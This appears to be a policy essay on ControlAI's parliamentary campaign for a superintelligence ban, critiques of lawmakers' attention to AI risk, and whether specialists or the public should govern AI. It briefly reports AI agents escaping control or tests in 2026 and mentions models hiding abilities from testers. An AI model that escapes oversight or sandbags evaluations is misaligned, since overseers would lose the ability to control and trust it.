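| ControlAI | Signed the statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
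| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Endorsed broad environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 1.4 |
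| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Not comparable |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

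The evaluation treats Zero Hour as probably the closest match, because it is also a small organisation asking parliamentarians to back a specific position. ControlAI gathered supporters about twice as fast, but the gap depends on how one counts. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before the evaluation's start date. ControlAI's average falls to about 4.7 a month, only a quarter higher than Zero Hour's, if one counts from then and includes only Westminster politicians, as Zero Hour's figure does. Zero Hour also had just one or two people working on Parliament, so each brought in between 1.9 and 3.7 supporters a month, compared with 2.6 for each of ControlAI's three. Zero Hour's average covers five and a half years, which will usually make it lower than an average over a campaign's first 16 months, when the campaign can approach the most sympathetic people.

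Some of the campaigns compared with ControlAI had large advantages. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI did, but Boris Johnson signed it within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already shown 61% public support for a referendum. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign had a 40-year-old activist network and collected its pledges during the Gaza conflict, as elections approached. Conservative insiders founded the Conservative Environment Network, but its membership fell to 49 after the 2024 election, which shows the risk of building a coalition that depends on one party.

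The Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005, is the strongest precedent because it ended in the kind of law it asked for. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion. Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, but 18 months after the launch the government announced a Climate Change Bill, which became law in November 2008. Like ControlAI, the campaign was asking for something new. No other country had a binding national climate law at the time, so MPs couldn't point to a foreign example that worked.

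The two campaigns differ a lot in scale. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, with 10 to 20 working on Parliament, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. In May 2026, ControlAI's roughly 46 MPs made up 7% of the Commons. The Big Ask's contribution to the Act is also uncertain, since the government might have legislated anyway.

This evaluation is not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and was able to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but they conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

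Some of their ratings are debatable too. They rate the issue's novelty as "very high" for ControlAI and "very low" for most of the other campaigns, but governments had already acknowledged the danger of catastrophic harm at the Bletchley summit by the time ControlAI started. They also chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns for the comparison. That makes it a hard test of ControlAI's speed, but it leaves out campaigns that won many signatures and then had no further effect, which are needed to estimate how often signatures lead to laws.

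### From the statement to a bill

When news of escaped AI agents broke in the summer of 2026, ControlAI already had supporters in Parliament. It drafted a bill, which Sobel presented on 8 September under a procedure that lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

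This is fairly good evidence that the coalition was ready. The American letter asking Speaker Johnson to recall the House gathered signatures much faster than briefings do. But it did not call for a specific law, whereas the British letter backed an existing bill.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was set for 13 November. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills usually have little chance of becoming law without government backing, and that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

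Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, also secured a Commons debate. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing superintelligence and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). That article gave the date as 26 October, but *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) later gave it as 19 November. The debate was the first only in the main chamber, as MPs had discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, their second debating room, in December 2025.

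### Canada and the United States

ControlAI is also trying this method in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The evaluation attributes several hearings on the risks of superintelligence to these meetings, but gives no evidence that the hearings would not have happened without them. Canadian MPs had their own reasons to look into AI, and in November 2025 their ethics committee was already studying the challenges it poses and how to regulate it (House of Commons of Canada, 2025).

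Over a similar period in the US, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar published the bill they had promised after Jacob Coxon's warning. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion could cover a system that is worse than people at many things but very good at a few dangerous ones.

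The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said "we shouldn't be playing such games."

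Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it under Democratic majorities, but President Trump could veto it. The evaluation doesn't link the bill to ControlAI's briefings, and Coxon's warning seems to be a more direct cause.

### Whether the signatures changed British policy

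On 20 May 2026, two weeks after the count reached 125, the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). That means regulating what people do with AI, while the campaign asks in its statement for rules on the most powerful systems themselves. Narayan's language became more open after the summer's incidents. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

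The biggest shift came on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public can trust AI to be a force for good. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the signatories had also asked for action through the G20. However, the announcement did not include a ban on superintelligence or binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. It included a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention the shutdown power in NC12.

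*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript in which the prime minister attributes his new position to conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, and with the AI Security Institute and other leaders. The institute had just warned in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Politicians don't always know or admit what influenced them, and Burnham may have found it easier to act because so many parliamentarians had already spoken up. Still, given these other influences, the signatures may have made little difference.

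Part of Burnham's account supports the case for engaging early. He praised a predecessor, Rishi Sunak, for setting up the institute in 2023. Three years later it had the expertise to warn a prime minister from another party. But Sunak could create and fund a public body, which backbenchers cannot do by signing a statement.

The campaigners can reply that 2026 is too early to judge. García Martínez describes the signatures as groundwork for an international ban and says that much remains to be done. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a bill would make the government reckon with the threat, which a bill could do even without passing. The Big Ask took three and a half years to produce an Act, but it had a government bill after 18 months. ControlAI does not have one after about two years. Zero Hour may be a better guide to what usually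 happens. It has nearly twice as many parliamentary supporters as ControlAI had in May, and the evaluation credits it with no law.

Their better argument is that the campaign takes little work. Three people working for 16 months comes to 48 months of work, or about eight working days per signature. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might consider that worthwhile even if the whole coalition raised the chance of a binding law by only one percentage point. But nobody has measured whether it raised the chance by one point, by ten or not at all. Signing a statement also doesn't mean that a lawmaker will act on it. At most 11 of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed by May co-sponsored Sobel's amendment, though the others may never have been asked. Trials that assign briefings at random can at least test whether a briefing changes what a legislator does.

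## The case that lawmakers' attention achieves little or does harm

ControlAI's strategy depends on lawmakers doing something useful once they understand AI risk. Critics doubt that they will, for different reasons. Some think lawmakers' attention fades before it changes anything, and others think industry ends up writing the rules. Believers in free experimentation worry that lawmakers will act too soon. Some people who take AI risk very seriously fear that raising the alarm could increase the risk.

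### Attention may fade before anything changes

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of fading attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He divided what he called the issue-attention cycle into five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure that the country can fix it quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some then get discouraged or bored, others prefer not to think about the problem, and a newer issue draws attention away. After that, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

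Downs thought this was most likely to happen when a problem hurt only a minority, its causes benefited many other people or a powerful few, and it was no longer exciting. AI-enabled fraud meets the first two conditions. Loss of control would hurt everyone, but it hasn't happened, so people have even less reason to keep paying attention to it. A steady supply of new incidents may keep the public's attention on AI. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat, speaks of "earth-shattering AI news practically every week" in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*.

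Lawmakers can also benefit from an issue without solving it. A member gets publicity for introducing a bill, whether or not it passes. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of AI bills, according to NOTUS, and few have passed. Jay Obernolte, who leads House Republicans on AI, became their policy chair, and his predecessor in the post praised his understanding of the subject. But the rewards aren't guaranteed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made AI regulation central to a congressional campaign and lost the primary in June 2026. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks ambition can help, because too few members had been studying the details. A member who has built a career on AI also has a reason to keep working on it after press coverage fades.

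Downs conceded that the agencies and programmes a government creates at the height of interest almost always outlast that interest and often have some effect. His example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, turned out to be a poor one, since Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. But Head Start, the preschool programme the office launched, outlived it by decades.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, as Downs would expect. But the peaks came while public concern was highest or just afterwards, so the government often acted before people lost interest. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after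 the peak decade than before it.

This is good evidence that attention leads to lasting changes in government, but it doesn't show that those changes work. A government can reorganise an agency without reducing any harm, and activity may have risen partly because the government was growing. The increase also varied a lot around the average. In transportation, the number of changes rose only from about 20 a decade to 22.

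Attention may also fade because a problem is getting better. Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) notes that most accounts of why acid rain left the news credit cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions. Downs's own test case was the environment more broadly, and Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* later found that large majorities of Americans were still deeply committed to it. People had stopped arguing about whether it mattered. So a drop in hearings on AI would not by itself prove Downs right.

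### Industry may write the rules

Some critics expect lawmakers to pass rules that benefit the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this view in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries try to use the government's power to force people to do things, which companies lack, for their own benefit. They often prefer protection from new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they competed with the railways between stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one station.

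Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. This is a stronger claim than saying that regulatory capture sometimes happens.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules can win public support. Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they sold illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also made the bootleggers richer.

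The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups.

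In Yandle's story both groups gain, because the bars do close on Sundays. Andreessen goes further and says that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to curb banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted it. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the Act's high costs did lead many smaller banks to leave the industry. But a rule can hurt small firms more than big ones even if the big ones didn't write it, and it might still make a financial crisis less likely.

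Small AI companies worry about regulation because a fixed cost takes up more of their revenue. If a mandatory safety audit costs $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of that revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $4 million in revenue spends half. A law could avoid this by covering only the largest developers, or by having the government pay for the audit.

By 2026 people on both the right and the left were making the capture argument. The Washington Examiner reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for a left-wing magazine, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a self-regulatory standards body looked like the beginnings of a cartel.

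After Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to push for strong guardrails, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, wrote that technology executives draft the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, Newsweek reports. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he added. He wanted a president and cabinet who would break out of this "doom loop".

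Massie's charge is hard to test as it stands, because it fits whether or not Congress acts. If Congress passes a law that Anthropic supports, that looks like capture, and if it passes nothing, it has resisted capture. A strict law that the leading developers opposed would count against him. So would evidence that companies ask for rules and don't get them, and there is already some. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to *Reverse regulatory capture*, OpenAI lobbied for weaker rules in Europe, so companies evidently don't all want the strictness that Andreessen's theory predicts, although lobbying for a weak law is also an attempt to control the result.

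Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives the fullest answer to Stigler in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). He calls Stigler's general claim "a kind of fairy tale". One of his counterexamples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. Carmakers strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein is defending a system he helped to run, and he chose the examples. They still show that a rule can pass without industry support, though Sunstein accepts that capture happens in some important cases.

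Stigler's own evidence also complicates Andreessen's version. Under the American quotas for importing oil, the smallest refineries got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But Stigler thought this was typical of industries with many firms, and there are few frontier AI developers, so the pattern may not hold for them.

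Lawmakers' attention can even undo regulatory capture. Susan Dudley, who also once ran the regulatory review office, recounts in the ProMarket collection that Senator Ted Kennedy held hearings on how airline and then trucking regulation affected consumers. Congress then deregulated both industries and eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had been one of Stigler's main examples of capture. The hearings weren't the only cause; Yandle also credits rising energy prices, new aircraft and economists' research. But it is hard to explain the deregulation with a theory in which politicians only ever serve the regulated industry.

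Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues for regulating AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution. Someone who accepts the capture argument can therefore still want lawmakers to pay attention, as long as they also hear from other people.

### Early rules may block benefits and fix mistakes in law

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer made the case against acting early. He thinks governments should let people try out new technologies and business models by default, and intervene in advance only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Otherwise they should deal with problems as they arise, for example through the courts. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors have to show that something is safe before they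 can use it. He argues that basing policy on the worst outcomes will prevent the best ones. This loss is also hard to notice, because people don't know which inventions, such as new medicines, they would otherwise have had.

Yandle gives examples of regulators writing bad guesses into rules. American regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, though a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much at lower cost. They also required cars to have catalytic converters, which only worked with unleaded petrol. Drivers who bought cheaper leaded petrol ruined the converters and polluted more than if their engines had been slightly modified instead. An AI law could go wrong in a similar way if it covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because it would miss any dangerous system that needed less.

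Public attention may make such mistakes harder to correct. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) found that in significant US laws from 1947 to 1992, Congress left less discretion to agencies on issues that typically attract more public attention. An agency can revise its own rules, but only Congress can amend a statute. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that attention caused the difference. Limiting an agency's discretion may also have a benefit, because industry may have less to gain from capturing the agency.

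Some politicians now hold a stronger view than Thierer's. "I'm against any form of preventing innovation in America," Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Scalise wants Congress to override what he called bad local policies. But such preemption can also write a guess into law. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which would be a long delay if the states turned out to be right.

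Thierer's own exception for serious harm is the best reply to his argument. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion in lost benefits. If it would remove a 10% chance of a wave of fraud costing $20 billion, the expected saving is only $2 billion, and it makes sense to wait. But the expected saving is $100 billion, ten times what the rule would cost, if it would remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If that disaster were human extinction, nobody could repair the damage later.

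These numbers are invented, and Andreessen objects to that. He calls the fear of extinction unscientific and asks what would falsify it. People who hold this fear owe him an answer, such as a list of AI abilities that would make them more or less worried if tests found them. But being unable to measure a risk is not a reason to treat it as zero. Lawmakers can also limit the damage from a bad guess by giving a rule an expiry date, which would fit Collingridge's advice to make mistakes easy to undo.

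### Alarm may backfire

In a 2023 essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, described how a warning about AI can backfire. Campaigners have to convince people both that AI could be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The first point is easier to understand, and someone who absorbs only that may decide that their own country has to build powerful AI first.

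Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions. Extra teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. Better information about how capable each team is can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. If a briefing persuades a minister to fund a national superintelligence project, that project adds a team to the race.

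It is much harder to show that this has happened. Miller points out in *Anthropic Armageddon* that China poured billions of dollars into its own chip industry after the US restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022. But China was already subsidising the industry, and the US had military reasons for the restrictions. This is evidence that export controls can provoke a rival, but only weak evidence that warnings about extinction do.

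Warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who make them, as the senior House Democrat who dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning told Solender. Some Republicans instead doubt the industry's motives, as Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*. In the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 74% of Americans also said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

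People who give honest estimates of AI risk can look foolish even when they are right. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic employees who backed Coxon, put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10%, according to Wimbish and Dayen. If the true figure is 10%, there is a 90% chance that no extinction will occur and the warning will seem mistaken. People who give such warnings can protect their credibility somewhat by also predicting smaller events that lawmakers can check, such as agents escaping from tests.

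One reply is that keeping quiet would not stop a race. American politicians were already talking about beating China in 2025, when few of them mentioned superintelligence, and companies advertise how powerful their systems are whether or not anyone warns about them. Alarm can also slow AI down. Fortune (2026) reports a complaint that Amodei has fuelled the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. Karnofsky also wanted people to speak up, but to explain why AI might be hard to control and not just that it will be powerful.

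The loss of credibility also seems to have been limited in Coxon's case. Dozens of members of Congress called for action after his warning, and even the sceptical Democrat told Solender that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI.

### Why the arguments don't fit together

In their strongest forms, these arguments contradict each other. If Downs is right that attention usually fades before much changes, there will be few early laws for Thierer to worry about. The arguments are consistent if most attention leads nowhere and the occasional law it produces is a bad one, but then the expected harm is smaller. For example, if attention produces a law 5% of the time, and the law would do $20 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion.

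The capture argument and the fear of a backlash give opposite accounts of Anthropic. Sacks sees the company's warnings as a sophisticated way to get rules that suit it, while the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* blames the company's political naivety for the backlash. After Anthropic lobbied for export controls on chips, the government imposed export controls on the company's own models, so if Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, it failed badly.

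The remedies conflict too. Someone who fears that attention will fade should want Congress to legislate quickly, while the public still cares, but Thierer would tell it to wait. More hearings with more independent witnesses should appeal to someone who fears capture, but they might spread the message about AI's power that worries Karnofsky.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between these critics and the campaigners is over a factual question, whether information influences lawmakers. If a briefing doesn't change what a legislator says, asks or votes for, the campaigners are wasting their time, but they are also unlikely to start a race.

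They also disagree about whether lawmakers' attention leads to effective laws. To find out, researchers would have to follow issues from the first hearings to what companies do years later, including issues on which Congress held hearings and then did nothing.

Finally, they disagree about whether industry gains control of the result. To judge this, it helps to compare what a company asked for with what the law requires, and to check whether the law hurts the company's smaller rivals more than it protects the public. These checks are more informative than the company's support alone, because a company can support a good law.

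## Who should be included: the case for specialists and the case for the public

People who fear that industry will write the rules for AI disagree about who else should take part. One group gives the main role to technical specialists, developers and responsible officials. The other also wants to include people without a commercial stake in AI, from academics to ordinary citizens. Both groups want specialists to do the technical work, but they differ on who should choose the goals and limits.

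### The case for specialists and officials

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for specialists on American television in May 2023. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said, adding that nobody in government could get it right, according to the technology site Futurism. Hetzner (2023) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that he preferred an agreement among the main companies not to start a "race to the bottom". By December 2024 Schmidt was saying that "Government has a role", according to Fortune (2024). His point about knowledge still holds, even though he changed his mind. Someone who has never trained a model will struggle to tell whether a safety test measures anything, and a rule based on a bad test may not protect anyone.

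Specialists also can't share everything they know. If a test shows that a model can help people make a biological weapon, publishing the details could help them too. Developers have trade secrets, and may tell an official bound by confidentiality things they would not say at a public meeting.

Speed is another argument for relying on specialists. In the summer of 2026, US officials twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because they feared cyberattacks. A group of citizens meeting over several weekends could hardly have decided these cases in time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how the heads of three leading developers would organise such decisions in future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, as an aviation regulator can ground a plane. Demis Hassabis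 of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries.

None of the three wants companies to make the final decision. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman has said government should make any decision to slow AI, so that democratic processes manage it.

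Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that elected leaders already represent the public. He was commenting on Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that Luckey wanted such decisions to stay "in the hands of the people", by which he meant the government, and called the alternative a "corporatocracy". Anduril sells to the Pentagon, but the argument is serious, because voters can remove a president or a legislator but not a chief executive or the head of a campaign group.

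That is a good reason to give officials the final decision, but a weaker reason for them to listen only to specialists, because a voter who chooses a candidate over tax policy has told officials nothing about AI. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, drew a different lesson from the same dispute. They advised trusting neither side and called for renovating democratic structures.

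### The claim of those affected

Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, a view called the all-affected principle. It seems to fit AI risk well, since a system that escaped human control in California could harm a farmer in Kenya who has never used it and has no vote in American elections.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a similar complaint in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. She thinks people deserve a say in how they are protected from AI and in what the disruption to their lives is for.

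The principle faces the boundary problem, which Frederick Whelan set out in 1983. A group can't decide democratically who belongs to it, because somebody first has to decide who may vote on that question. Robert Goodin added in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. He concluded that the principle should cover everyone any possible decision might affect. For most subjects that is an enormous number of people, and for superintelligence it is all of humanity, including people not yet born.

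Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. But somebody would have to measure those stakes. If a regulator cancels an AI model, for example, they would have to judge whether an engineer who loses a job has more at stake than a pensioner who avoids a tiny chance of death.

The boundary problem makes it hard to draw up a list of voters. It is a much weaker argument for letting a few companies and governments decide for everyone, because almost any sensible boundary would include far more people. People could also have a say without voting on decisions themselves. Representatives, or a sample of people chosen by lot, could speak for a population too large to assemble.

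### Acceptable risk as a question of values

Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and identify what would prevent it, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

Older industries write down how much risk they accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

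AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can give real help to someone making a weapon, without saying how large a chance of disaster it would still accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many relied on words like "severe" without measurable conditions, though some may have improved since. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses. Companies are therefore already making value judgements about other people's safety in a way that outsiders can't easily inspect.

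*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry cannot set risk thresholds alone, partly because damage that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties, rather than developers, to set the thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher, accusing AI technologists of trying to set risk tolerances themselves in place of democratic deliberation.

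The examples from aviation and nuclear power don't fully support the case for the public, though, because regulators published those figures without a public vote. The argument from values is a strong reason to take the decision away from developers, but it doesn't settle whether officials, legislators or a wider public should make it.

### What outsiders notice

Schmidt himself gave a reason to include outsiders. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that people with similar backgrounds build tools that make sense to them without understanding how others will use them.

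Driverless cars show who might be missing if only specialists take part. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard whose list of people to consider includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. A wheelchair user might ask whether the car's sensors recognise somebody low to the ground who crosses slowly, which an engineer might not think of until after an accident.

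In *AI + Democracy*, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, compares this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's case for markets. No central authority can know everything it needs to, so it has to draw on information scattered among many people.

There is a little experimental evidence for including the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and used them to refine a model. Landemore reports that it gave less biased answers than the standard model in some areas, and takes this as evidence that public input can improve AI as well as make it more legitimate. But many people know bias from experience, so the result is little evidence that they would notice a model hiding its abilities from testers. For loss of control, the most useful outsiders may be academics and independent security researchers,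 who are specialists but not developers.

### Whether open rules last longer

Supporters of inclusion also expect rules made in public to last. Opponents who had a fair hearing may be more willing to accept defeat, and drafters learn about objections while they can still change the text.

Advocates of openness often cite Britain's rules on embryo research, which ban experiments on embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, credits the settlement with taking IVF out of party politics in Britain while Americans continued to fight over it. One case can't show that openness was the reason. The law professor Simon Chesterman notes that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which makes limits easier to agree on. Openness can also give opponents time to organise. This argument needs historical evidence more than the other arguments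 for inclusion do.

### Developers' conflict of interest

A developer that cancels a model loses all the revenue it would have earned. If it builds the model and something goes badly wrong, other people bear most of the damage. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits, all to its developer, but carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, so the model isn't worth building. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Even honest managers who calculate correctly would expect a profit of $4.5 billion.

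The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that "those who hope to get rich from AI" will have everyone else's interests at heart. Sue Halpern, who quotes Marcus in The New York Review of Books, points to Altman, who repeatedly called for regulation but threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over a draft law he found too onerous. In *Whether democracy can survive AI will depend on us*, Neff expects technology leaders to put private gain over public gain if they decide what to build.

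People outside the industry have interests too. A union protects its members' jobs, an academic may depend on a company's grant, and a citizen may want a cheap chatbot. But these interests differ, so they are less likely to produce the same error. Independent specialists can also correct for developers' bias, so this argument alone doesn't show that ordinary citizens need to be included.

### Verity Harding's argument in *AI Needs You*

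*AI Needs You* (Harding, 2024) combines several of these arguments. Harding studied history, advised Britain's deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, and later led global policy at DeepMind. In those jobs she saw what she described to TIME as a "huge democratic deficit", with elected representatives knowing far less about technology than the companies did.

Harding's argument in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* begins with the claim that technology is never neutral. She explains that politics and culture decide whose research gets money and how society receives the results. If so, the people building AI are already making political choices, and in a democracy other people are entitled to take part in them.

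Harding separates understanding a technology from deciding what to do with it. In a podcast interview that Marshall (2024) wrote up in *Who's responsible for AI?*, she said that technical knowledge doesn't make a person's opinion about AI more or less valid. Sometimes such knowledge doesn't help. Harding is happy for AI to recommend a television programme but would be much more nervous about an AI doctor. A specialist can measure how often the AI doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, but a patient can judge as well as a programmer whether patients should be able to insist on a human who answers for the mistake.

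Harding wants non-experts to help set AI's purposes and limits, as she believes societies did with space exploration, IVF and the early internet. Her publisher, Princeton University Press, summarises the aims as AI that is peaceful in intent, accepts limitations, serves purpose before profit and rests on public trust. *Why AI Needs You*, from Pembroke College, Oxford, quotes her as saying, "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone." She doesn't suggest that the public should design models or safety tests.

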